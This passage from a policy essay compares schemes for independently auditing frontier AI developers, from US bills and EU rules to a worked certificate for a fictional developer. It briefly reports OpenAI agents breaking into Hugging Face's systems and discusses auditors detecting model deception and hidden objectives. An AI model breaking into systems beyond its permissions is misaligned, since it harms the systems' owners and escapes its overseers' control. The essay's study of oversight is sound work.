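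Licensed auditors would see records and systems and could question staff. They would report at least every six months, sending each report to the government and the developer at the same time so that the developer had less chance to get findings softened first. If an auditor decided that an earlier favourable finding no longer held, perhaps because the model had gained a new ability, it would have seven days to report this. This is close to having findings expire, but an old finding would stand until the auditor noticed the change. The government could also order an extra assessment to check a result, but it would not have to do so routinely, whereas the researchers in Gujarat checked results routinely.

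The bill's licensing rules would give auditors a reason to be strict, because an auditor that stayed silent about a problem could lose its whole business. The government would have to revoke an auditor's licence if models the auditor had verified turned out to lack adequate protection, unless the auditor had reported the problem and recommended an adequate fix.

The threat would be less convincing if there were only one or two licensed auditors, and the bill makes some provision for a possible shortage. An auditor could subcontract parts of its work to specialists, and the Government Accountability Office would report every year on whether there were enough auditors and whether they were independent of the industry. But the duty to retain a licensed auditor would start only a year after the government first licensed one that could take on a client, so it would never start if nobody qualified.

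Licensed auditors would also be immune from almost all lawsuits over a catastrophe involving a model they had assessed. Victims could sue only for death or serious injury, and would have to prove willful misconduct by clear and convincing evidence. Few organisations might accept the work without some protection, since a single catastrophe could bankrupt any auditor. But these rules would leave a merely careless auditor with little to fear except losing its licence.

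Developers would face civil penalties of up to $1 million per violation, with each day counted as a separate violation. An auditor that found an imminent catastrophic risk would have to tell the Secretary of Commerce within 72 hours, and the Secretary could suspend the model. American privacy certifiers could not rely on a regulator to intervene so quickly.

The FRONTIER Act's sponsors want a single national standard to prevent a patchwork of state rules, according to the Office of Rep. Jay Obernolte's *Obernolte, Trahan Introduce Bipartisan FRONTIER Act*. The bill would stop states from imposing new duties on developers in areas including third-party auditing, which would probably end the Illinois audits. California's two laws might survive because they regulate auditors and require nothing of developers. Not everyone in the industry wants federal audits. A critic quoted in the Washington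 Examiner's *The pitfalls facing the bipartisan AI regulation bill* objected to the "aggressive auditing regime" in an earlier draft.

### Proposals from OpenAI and Anthropic

OpenAI supports parts of the FRONTIER Act, including the independent audits, according to CBS News' *OpenAI backs measure that would require independent audits of AI models*. The company had never before backed a federal requirement of this kind. In June, it had proposed what it called "reverse federalism", in which Congress would turn state laws such as those of California, New York and Illinois into national rules, as the Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) explains.

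Like OpenAI, the large companies that founded TRUSTe supported outside review. They did so partly to avoid a privacy law, while OpenAI is asking for a law with penalties. But a national law could benefit OpenAI by replacing stricter state rules, so its support is not evidence that the audits would be demanding.

Anthropic went further in June. The Assembly committee quotes an essay by Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, arguing that the government should be able to block or reverse the release of an unsafe model, much as aviation regulators can ground an aircraft. A framework that Anthropic published with the essay would require developers to engage an evaluator with no financial interest in them. The evaluator would see the unredacted risk report and the most capable models, and would state in a published review whether it agreed with the developer's main claims and whether the redactions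 were appropriate.

METR already works at Anthropic in roughly this way, but the framework would extend such reviews to every covered developer. It would also generally prevent developers from restricting what evaluators publish, except for confidential information. Anthropic suggested that governments explore licences for evaluators and arrange public or pooled funding. This would stop developers from controlling payment, as the Gujarat experiment did, but they would apparently still choose their evaluators.

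In October, Politico published a confidential bill that Anthropic had been circulating in Congress. According to The Next Web's *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash* (2026), the bill would let the government block a model only by showing a court that there was an imminent catastrophic risk, and evaluators would not need a licence. Without licences, a regulator would have no easy way to remove a lenient evaluator. Safety advocates called the bill weaker than the main bill before Congress. It would also have overridden some state laws, but Anthropic called that passage "not precise enough" and promised to rewrite it.

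### The European code of practice

The European Union's AI Act requires developers of the most capable general-purpose models to evaluate them and reduce "systemic" risks, such as help with biological weapons or loss of human control. Developers can show compliance through the voluntary code of practice for general-purpose AI, which the European Commission published in July 2025. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google signed it, and Meta declined. Companies that do not sign must still obey the Act.

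Developers that sign the code's chapter on safety agree to have qualified independent evaluators, as well as their own staff, test their models. A developer can skip outside evaluation if the new model is similarly safe to one already assessed, or if the developer looks early for a qualified evaluator, for example through a public call lasting 20 business days, and fails to find one. In the second case, it must allow for the extra uncertainty when it decides whether the risk is acceptable.

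The first exception depends on the developer's own comparison, although the Commission's AI Office can question it. The second is realistic, given how few evaluators there are, but it lets a developer benefit from a half-hearted search. The code suits fast-changing models better than an annual audit does, because it ties evaluation to new models instead of the calendar. The public learns less, however, since the developer sends its full report to the AI Office and publishes a summary only where necessary to deal with the risks.

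Since August 2026, the Commission has been able to fine these developers up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, for breaking the Act. The maximum penalty is much larger than in Illinois, but the Commission has had this power for only a few months.

### ISO/IEC 42001 and TrustArc's AI certificate

Companies can also buy certificates that no law requires. ISO/IEC 42001, an international standard published in December 2023, covers how an organisation manages AI: its policies, responsibilities, risk assessments and procedures for correcting problems. Anthropic announced in January 2025 that it had obtained a certificate.

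The certificate provides little evidence of whether a particular model is safe. A company defines the part of its business that the certificate covers and can leave out some of the standard's controls if it justifies doing so. A developer could therefore have an excellent procedure for recording risks and still release a model that helps with cyberattacks. The certificate usually lasts three years, with a shorter check each year. These checks are infrequent for a developer that updates its models every month.

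Supervision is better than for website seals, because national accreditation bodies check the certifiers, and another standard, ISO/IEC 42006, sets requirements for those that certify AI management systems. But the client still chooses and pays its certifier. The allegations against Delve concerned ISO 27001 certification, which uses the same basic arrangement.

TrustArc, TRUSTe's successor, sells a "Responsible AI" certificate under the TRUSTe name. The certificate mainly covers data protection and AI governance, so it may be useful to a company that uses AI to handle customers' records. It does not test for the catastrophic risks that concern Illinois legislators. TrustArc both writes the criteria and decides who meets them, as TRUSTe did for websites. The FTC's order against TRUSTe still prohibits it from making false statements about how it reviews companies, which gives customers some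 protection they would not have with a new certifier.

### The schemes compared

The FRONTIER Act column describes the licensed assessments of the largest developers.

| | California SB 813 and AB 1405 | Illinois SB 315 | FRONTIER Act | Anthropic's June framework | EU code of practice | ISO/IEC 42001 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Status | Signed, registry from 2029 | Signed, audits from 2028 | In House committee | Proposal | In use | In use |
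| Who must be audited | Nobody | Developers above 10^26 calculations and $500 million in revenue | Developers above $5 billion in revenue and $10 billion in AI spending | Developers of advanced models | Companies that sign, with exceptions | Nobody |
| Who chooses and pays | Client, with no fees tied to results | Developer, with no fees tied to results | Developer, from licensed auditors | Developer chooses, pooled or public funding suggested | Developer chooses | Client |
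| Access | Left to the contract | Necessary materials | Materials, records, staff and systems | Unredacted risk report, best models, answers to questions | Enough to evaluate the model | Whatever the certificate covers |
| Publication | Not required | Summary and redacted report | Summary and redacted report | Evaluator's own review | Summary where necessary | Certificate |
| Renewal | No fixed term for IVOs | Every year | At least every six months | Regular, no interval set | With new models | Yearly checks, new certificate after three years |
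| Supervision of auditors | Registry and designation | None | Federal licence | Standards, perhaps licences | No separate licence | Accreditation |
| Sanctions | Auditor loses registration or designation | Developer pays up to $1 million, then $3 million | Developer pays up to $1 million a day, auditor loses licence | Government could block a model, in Amodei's essay | Fines under the AI Act | Loss of certificate or accreditation |
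| Legal benefit to the developer | Audit is relevant in court | Meets a legal duty | Meets a legal duty | Would meet a legal duty | Helps show compliance with the AI Act | None directly |

In every scheme, the company under review chooses its own reviewer. A federal licence would limit the choice to government-approved auditors, and a ban on conditional fees removes the most obvious abuse. Neither measure would stop a developer from replacing a strict auditor with a more lenient one the following year. A rule requiring developers to publish their reasons for changing auditors would make this riskier, but none of these schemes has one.

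Facebook's 2020 order required the company to tell its auditor about problems without being asked. None of the three American laws requires this of AI developers, and neither does the FRONTIER Act. The FRONTIER Act would give auditors access "upon request", which helps only an auditor that knows what to ask for. In Illinois, a developer must tell the state about a critical safety incident within 72 hours, but the engrossed text does not mention telling the auditor. The Illinois text also counts the theft of a model as a critical safety incident only if someone dies or is injured, while the FRONTIER Act would count any theft.

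Unless Congress acts first, developers may choose auditors for their first compulsory audits before any American government has checked whether those auditors are competent. Illinois requires the first audits in 2028. California's rules for IVOs are due the same year, and its registry doesn't have to open until 2029.

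## Designing a certification scheme for frontier AI developers

The laws and proposals of 2026 each correct some weaknesses of privacy certification. A better scheme could combine their rules and add a few that none of them has. Its designers would first have to decide what a certificate should contain, because that determines what an auditor has to find out.

### What a certificate should contain

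Suppose a developer called Larch promises that nobody can copy the weights of its models without approval from two people. Weights are the numbers inside a model that determine its answers, and a thief who copied them could run the model without any of Larch's safeguards. An auditor could spend months reviewing this promise and then award Larch a "certified secure" seal. Customers would understand the seal at once, but they would not know whether the auditor had examined all of Larch's models or only one, or whether it had tested the protections or just read about them.

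A seal also looks the same on an excellent company and a barely adequate one. One auditor interviewed for the Ada Lovelace Institute's *Going pro?* (2025) complained that a company could meet some criteria of ISO/IEC 42001 "by doing the littlest amount or by doing an enormous amount".

Brundage and colleagues propose a standard audit report. The auditor would set out what it examined, what it left out and why, how much assurance it offers, its conclusions and reservations, its reasoning, and the fixes it recommends. Kalkar, Chowdhury and colleagues (2026), in *Key Institutional Considerations for Designing Effective Independent Verification Organizations*, would add the exact version of the system and the uses that the finding covers. They also want "insufficient evidence" to be a valid result. If the only results are pass and fail, an auditor who has seen too little must either pass the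 company on trust or fail it without proof, so a company could gain by withholding evidence.

The two papers disagree about what an audit should cover. Brundage and colleagues want auditors to judge the company as a whole, because an auditor can be right about a well-guarded public model and miss a riskier one that only employees use. Kalkar and colleagues want each finding to apply to one service in one setting, never to a developer in general, because the same model may need no outside review for drafting emails but a thorough one for screening job applicants. A certificate could address both concerns by making separate claims, each with its own scope, and listing everything at the company that the auditor did not examine.

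A more detailed certificate won't help people who never read it. *Going pro?* cites a British survey in which 53% of respondents wrongly believed that AI tools must be certified before they go on the market. The certificate's first line should therefore give both the result and the most important exclusion from its scope.

### The four AI Assurance Levels

An assurance level describes the scrutiny behind a conclusion, not how safe the developer is, so an auditor could conclude with high assurance that a developer's protections are terrible. Brundage and colleagues define four AI Assurance Levels (AALs). The last row of the table gives their estimates from January 2026, which assumed early investment in the methods for the higher levels.

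| | AAL-1, limited | AAL-2, moderate | AAL-3, high | AAL-4, very high |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Duration | Weeks to a few months | Months | Several years | Continuous |
| Access | Queries to several versions of a model, a few internal documents | Partial access to model internals, logs, safety documents, staff | All models, training data, processes and decisions | The same, plus tamper-evident records and short-notice inspections |
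| What the auditor takes on trust | Most of the company's statements | That samples are representative and the company is not actively deceiving the auditor | That the monitoring works and at least one auditor is honest and competent | That nobody has an evasion technique unknown to experts |
| What the auditor can miss | Gaps between documents and practice | Problems outside the samples, sophisticated fraud | Deception that corrupts the monitoring itself | Very little |
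| Cost | $300,000 to $600,000 | $1 million or more | Several million dollars a year | Several million dollars a year |
| Ready | Already in use | Early to mid-2026 | Perhaps early 2027 | Perhaps late 2027 |

At AAL-1, Larch's auditor might read a description of the two-person rule and interview the head of security. At AAL-2, the auditor would choose some of Larch's servers and try to break the rule on them. At AAL-3, it would monitor every known copy of the weights for years. Only an AAL-4 auditor could expect to find a data centre that Larch had hidden.

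AAL-1 audits exist today, but AAL-2 audits exist at best in part. METR's longest assessment at Anthropic was long enough for an AAL-2 audit and included the necessary internal records and staff interviews, but METR apparently did not test the unreleased models. Audits at the two highest levels are still at the research stage.

Brundage and colleagues recommend AAL-1 as the minimum for frontier AI and AAL-2 as the near-term goal for the most advanced developers. The privacy cases suggest a stricter minimum for some claims, because an AAL-1 auditor relies heavily on what the company tells it, much as PwC worked from Facebook's own list of assertions. If a false claim could lead to the theft of a dangerous model, AAL-2 seems the least that outsiders should accept. Reaching AAL-2 may be hard at first, because methods for checking that model weights are protected are, according to Brundage and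 colleagues, far less developed than ordinary security audits.

### Eight principles and a supervisor

The assurance levels are one of eight principles that Brundage and colleagues propose:

1. Cover misuse, unintended behaviour, theft of models or data, and social harms such as addiction to AI.
2. Examine the whole company as well as its individual models.
3. State the assurance level of each conclusion.
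4. Give auditors deep access under strong security.
5. Keep findings current, and let them lapse when their assumptions fail.
6. Use independent auditors with deep expertise.
7. Follow a repeatable process, but let auditors choose their methods and widen the scope.
8. Report the results clearly and in a standard form.

Brundage and colleagues want a supervisor for the auditors because audit standards can be so rigid that companies work towards the checklist instead of towards safety, or so loose that companies pick lenient auditors and auditors do careless work. Committees also tend to take years to revise a standard, while AI changes within months. They propose a non-profit body modelled on the American accounting board. It could revoke an auditor's accreditation, fine the auditor, or have a second firm repeat an audit with the same access. As a private body, it could pay its staff more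 than a government does, and people from outside the AI and auditing industries would hold a significant share of the seats on its board.

Frontier AI developers may create a standards body before a legislature does. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google have discussed creating one, according to The Information's *Inside the AI Industry's Behind-the-Scenes Push to Police Itself*. Developers understand the technology and could act sooner. But an industry coalition also wrote the guidelines behind the first privacy seals, and those guidelines required little of its members.

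Kalkar and colleagues add that the supervisor should not evaluate AI systems itself, to avoid a conflict of interest. A separate government institute could test certified models and pass its results to the supervisor.

### One developer from appointment to withdrawal

Here is how Larch's promise about its weights might fare under a complete scheme, which borrows most of its machinery from Kalkar and colleagues.

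An independent fund administrator appoints the auditor for three years from firms that the supervisor has recognised for work on model security. Larch may object to a firm with a conflict of interest but cannot name the replacement. By contrast, TRUSTe's clients could leave whenever they liked, and Facebook picked its own assessor.

Larch pays $1.5 million into a compulsory fund before the work starts. The administrator pays the auditor $1.2 million of this, whatever the result, and keeps the rest for re-checks and disputes. TRUSTe, by contrast, earned nothing when it turned a website away. The auditor may not sell Larch advice on fixing the problems it finds, so it never has to judge its own work, which Kratos may have had to do at Microsoft.

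The auditor files a plan with the supervisor before testing anything. The auditor asks for a list of every place where Larch stores weights, a year of access records, and interviews with engineers. Larch objects that one storage site belongs to a cloud provider and offers a written description of the controls there instead. An arbitrator rules within a week that the auditor may test that site remotely. Kalkar and colleagues take this step from the European Union's Digital Services Act, which lets a platform propose an alternative when researchers request its data. If Larch still refused, the auditor would report insufficient evidence. Brundage and colleagues would go further and have the auditor draw a negative conclusion from an unjustified refusal, as financial auditors do.

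Larch must also disclose any security incident it already knows about. Facebook had no such duty to PwC when Cambridge Analytica obtained its users' data.

Larch lists eleven sites where it stores model weights. The auditor compares the list with electricity bills and network records and finds a twelfth, a research cluster that holds last year's model. At each site, the auditor stores a file of random numbers under the same protection as the weights. A tester with an ordinary engineer's account then tries to copy the file out with only one approval. The system blocks the attempt at the eleven listed sites, but at the research cluster the tester copies the file out in forty minutes. An auditor that relied on Larch's list would have missed this failure, much as TRUSTe's scans missed most or all of the children's pages on some websites.

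Larch disputes the finding, arguing that the model on the cluster is obsolete and that the promise was never meant to cover it. The administrator appoints a panel of auditors who had no part in the first audit. The idea comes from Britain's Financial Conduct Authority, which can require an outside expert to review a firm it regulates. The panel repeats the test and gets the same result. It accepts that the older model is less dangerous, but points out that Larch's promise covered all its models. Larch then adds the second approval, and the auditor tests the cluster again. Both the failure and the repair stay on the record. By contrast, a children's privacy program need not report a violation that a member promptly corrects.

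The supervisor and Larch's board receive the full report. The auditor publishes this certificate:

| Item | Entry |
|---|---|
| Claim | Copying the weights of any Larch model requires approval from two people |
| Result | True at eleven sites. False at one site until May 20, since corrected |
| Not examined | Physical break-ins, and whether the models are safe to use |
| Scope | Twelve storage sites, tested from March 2 to May 29 |
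| Evidence | Copying tests at every site, twelve months of access records, 18 interviews |
| Assurance level | AAL-2. The auditor assumed that Larch was not deliberately deceiving it |
| Expiry | May 29 next year, or earlier if Larch changes the approval rule or suffers a theft. Does not cover new sites |

Larch can ask for redactions, but the arbitrator decides whether to allow them. The public learned what PwC had written about Facebook only because campaigners used the law to obtain redacted copies.

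In September Larch finishes a new model and stores it at a thirteenth site. The public register immediately shows the promise as unverified at that site. The auditor needs two days to run the copying test there, then extends the certificate. By contrast, when TRUSTe skipped a review, the client's seal stayed up.

The following January, an engineer tells the auditor that managers switched off the second approval for five weeks to move weights faster. Larch had told nobody. The auditor suspends the certificate that day, gives Larch ten days to reply, then withdraws it and publishes the reason in the register. The children's program that expelled Miniclip never explained why, and Miniclip kept claiming membership for about four years.

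The supervisor also opens the auditor's file, because the access records could have revealed the change weeks earlier. Kalkar and colleagues suggest three verdicts on an audit: accepted, accepted with corrections, or materially deficient. An auditor with a serious or repeated deficiency could not take new assignments while the supervisor reviewed its recognition.

### How much evidence supports each rule

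Few of these rules are based on experiments. The best evidence comes from the Gujarat study of pollution auditors, although measuring pollution is much easier than assessing an AI model.

There is also some experimental evidence on access. Goyal, Cen and Ho (2026), in *Audits Need Access, Data, and Compute. But How Much?*, trained small neural networks to act as auditors. They varied how far each one could see into the model, how many queries it could make and how large it was, and gave the networks three tasks:

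- To estimate how differently a model treated two groups, a network gained more from extra queries and computing power than from deeper access. The researchers trained 1,650 small models for this test.
- To detect whether a developer had passed off a model's answer to one input as its answer to another, access to the model's internals was decisive.
- To detect lies by four large language models, seeing a single internal layer made most of the difference. More access did not always help with kinds of lies that were absent from the network's training.

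Goyal and colleagues also cite an exercise in which a team with access to a model's weights and training data discovered its hidden objective, while a team that could only query the model did not. These results support giving auditors deep access when they suspect deception. For other audits, the results suggest that a developer that wants to protect its model's internals could offer more queries and computing power instead. But most of the models were tiny, and the simulated auditors did not have to deal with a company's lawyers.

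| Rule | Kind of evidence | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| An outside body appoints and pays the auditor, and others re-check the work | Experiment | Gujarat, as a package |
| Deep access when the auditor suspects deception | Experiment | Goyal and colleagues, mostly on small models |
| Test conduct as well as documents | Case history | ControlScan, TRUSTe's children's program |
| Tell the auditor about known incidents | Case history | Facebook and Cambridge Analytica |
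| Findings expire unless the auditor renews them | Case history | TRUSTe's missed reviews |
| A public register with reasons for withdrawal | Case history | US-EU Safe Harbor, Miniclip |
| A supervisor inspects audit files | Case history | American accounting board |
| Four assurance levels | Judgment | Brundage and colleagues |
| Arbitration, review panels and several versions of a report | Judgment | Practice in finance and European law |

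The case histories are good evidence of what went wrong but weaker evidence that a particular rule would have prevented it. Research on AI audits will not provide stronger evidence soon. *A Chain Is Only as Strong as Its Weakest Link* (2026), a review of work on audits of AI systems, found that over 66% of the audits were concepts or proposals. More than half of the documents it reviewed did not specify who the auditor should be.

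### Strictness and uptake

A scheme as demanding as Larch's would cost more than a million dollars a year per developer and would need a kind of auditor that is very rare. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body of AI developers, makes the best case for something lighter. It argues that outside assessments complement a company's internal work but cannot replace it, and that developers should engage assessors at the times and depths "most likely to produce meaningful test signals". For a model far from any dangerous threshold, a targeted check of the company's own tests may be enough. This would save scarce experts for the models that matter most. Reviewers can also improve a test's design if they see it before the company relies on it.

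The weakness of this approach is that the developer decides how close its model is to a threshold, and therefore how much scrutiny it gets.

Interviewees for *Going pro?* disagreed about whether to start with imperfect standards. Some thought these would at least create momentum, while others feared that even a short period of weak standards would make audits symbolic. TRUSTe's history supports the second group, since its standards began low and the fees gave it little reason to raise them. Kalkar and colleagues suggest adding duties as researchers validate the methods behind them, which is sensible if a regulator decides when each duty begins. The law could also exempt small developers from the expensive levels, because Brundage and colleagues warn that some start-ups might otherwise not launch their products.

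### Independence and expertise

The people who know most about frontier models tend to work for the companies that build them, have recently left, or own their shares. *Trust but Verify* (2026), a report on California's AI policy from the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, shows how small the field is. By the time it appeared, one contributor had moved to Anthropic, one to OpenAI and one to a California state agency.

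A strict rule against ties between auditors and developers could exclude the auditors most likely to find a subtle problem. The Frontier Model Forum would let a developer's own staff carry out some open-ended assessments, if they are independent enough of the team that ran the original tests. These staff would know where to look, but they would report to the same executives as that team, and Facebook's case shows how much an assessor can miss when the company sets the terms of the assessment.

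*Who Audits Whom, on What Substrate, with What Evidence?* (2026) ranks audit arrangements on four levels. The lowest is self-review, followed by review by a second team under the same managers, and then review by an outside firm that the company pays. The highest is review by an auditor that someone else appoints and pays, with enforceable rights of access. Most outside audits of algorithms are at the third level.

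Financial auditors often treat a client as a threat to their independence once it provides 10% or 15% of their fees. An AI auditor that worked only for five frontier developers, and earned the same from each, would get 20% of its fees from each, so it would need other clients to stay under that limit. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (2026) lists another remedy, which is for a regulator to rotate auditors among companies so that they do not become too familiar with their clients. In a field this small, rotation might replace the only qualified team with a worse one.

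Brundage and colleagues offer a more practical rule, under which the lead auditor may not own shares in the company, but a recent employee may still help with a narrow technical task if someone else leads the audit. Kalkar and colleagues would also test evaluators' skill by inserting simulated cases into their ordinary work, as some forensic laboratories do. This would give the supervisor evidence of competence that does not depend on past employers. The UK government's *Trusted third-party AI assurance roadmap* starts with a voluntary code of ethics and a list of the skills an assessor needs, and leaves professional certification for later.

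AI tools could make up for some of the shortage of people, but if an auditor uses a developer's own model to search the developer's records, the audit may have the same blind spots as the model. Suppose the developer's model and the auditor's tool each miss 10% of faults. If their errors are independent, 1% of faults will escape both. If their errors have a correlation of 0.5, 5.5% will escape both (0.1 × 0.1 + 0.5 × 0.09). The auditor should therefore use another company's model for at least part of the work.

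### Confidentiality and publication

The case for secrecy is strong when the audit concerns security. If the auditor had published the gap at Larch's research cluster before Larch closed it, thieves would have known where to attack. Auditors are also a risk, since every outsider with access is another person a spy could bribe or hack. At least two frontier developers have already lost research secrets to theft, according to Brundage and colleagues. The Frontier Model Forum therefore wants assessors to prove that they can protect sensitive information before they receive any, and then to receive only what they need.

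But a developer that sets the minimum can also decide what the auditor finds. After OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face's systems, three researchers carried out the only outside investigation, working for six days at OpenAI's offices, according to Goyal and colleagues. The researchers had seven questions, agreed in advance, and could not query the main model involved. OpenAI could redact anything that was not already public.

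In September 2026 the chief executive of Anthropic said that evaluators should be able to publish key findings "without editorial control", and OpenAI soon endorsed "editorial independence". Yet both companies had sought significant control over publication, according to two people quoted in Reuters' *Behind AI industry’s call for independent reviews* (2026). The measures under discussion included having company staff watch evaluators work and barring evaluators at one developer from working at another at the same time. Both would protect trade secrets. But having staff watch might also frighten employees who want to report a problem, and it would show the company how the evaluators test. Barring simultaneous work for other developers would make each evaluator more dependent on a single developer.

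Kalkar and colleagues would give different readers different versions of the audit report. The company and the supervisor would see the full version, a court or regulator would see it when required to act, and the public would receive a structured statement of the scope, result and limitations. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* also mentions a legal right to publish critical findings. The two proposals are compatible if the auditor may always publish its conclusion and an arbitrator may delay only the details that would help an attacker or a competitor. The developer should have to justify each delay, and each delay should have an end date.

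### Auditors' liability

Brundage and colleagues fear that liability would lead good auditors to refuse the most dangerous systems, where outside scrutiny is most valuable. If an auditor earns $1 million for an audit and has a one in a thousand chance of having to pay $1 billion for damage caused by a failure it overlooked, the expected cost equals its entire fee. A developer might also sue the auditor over an honest but damaging report.

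Too much protection from lawsuits, however, removes a reason to be careful. The near-immunity in the FRONTIER Act would probably protect a firm that, out of laziness, tested only two of Larch's twelve sites.

Brundage and colleagues prefer to make an auditor's protection from liability depend on following good practice, and they insist that the developer or the auditor remain liable for any harm within the audit's scope. One way to do this is to protect careful auditors completely and limit a negligent auditor's liability to several times its fee. The developer, which controls the model and profits from it, would remain liable for the rest. An auditor that lied would have no protection. No one has tried this in AI, and any choice of multiple would be a guess.

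### Legal rewards and easy passes

Few companies joined the privacy schemes without an outside incentive, and a legal benefit costs a government little to offer. In May 2026 Connecticut created a pilot program in which up to five approved organisations will assess AI systems, and companies that pass can use the result as evidence in civil cases. Careful developers deserve some credit in court, and the prospect of that credit may persuade them to let auditors in.

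Such a benefit, like the presumption in California's 2025 bill, also makes a lenient auditor more valuable. Brundage and colleagues warn that granting a broad liability shield in return for a shallow audit would leave almost everyone else worse off. Most of this danger disappears if developers cannot choose their auditors, as in Larch's scheme, but a developer could still press for a narrow scope. Any benefit should therefore apply only to harms that the auditor actually examined, and a developer that withheld evidence should lose it. For example, Larch's certificate might help it in a lawsuit over stolen weights, but not in one over bad medical advice.

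A government could also reward developers for being audited rather than for passing. For example, it could let any developer bid for public contracts once an appointed auditor has published a report, whatever the result, and leave the buyer to decide whether the findings are acceptable. Larch would then benefit from a lenient auditor only if the buyer didn't read the report.
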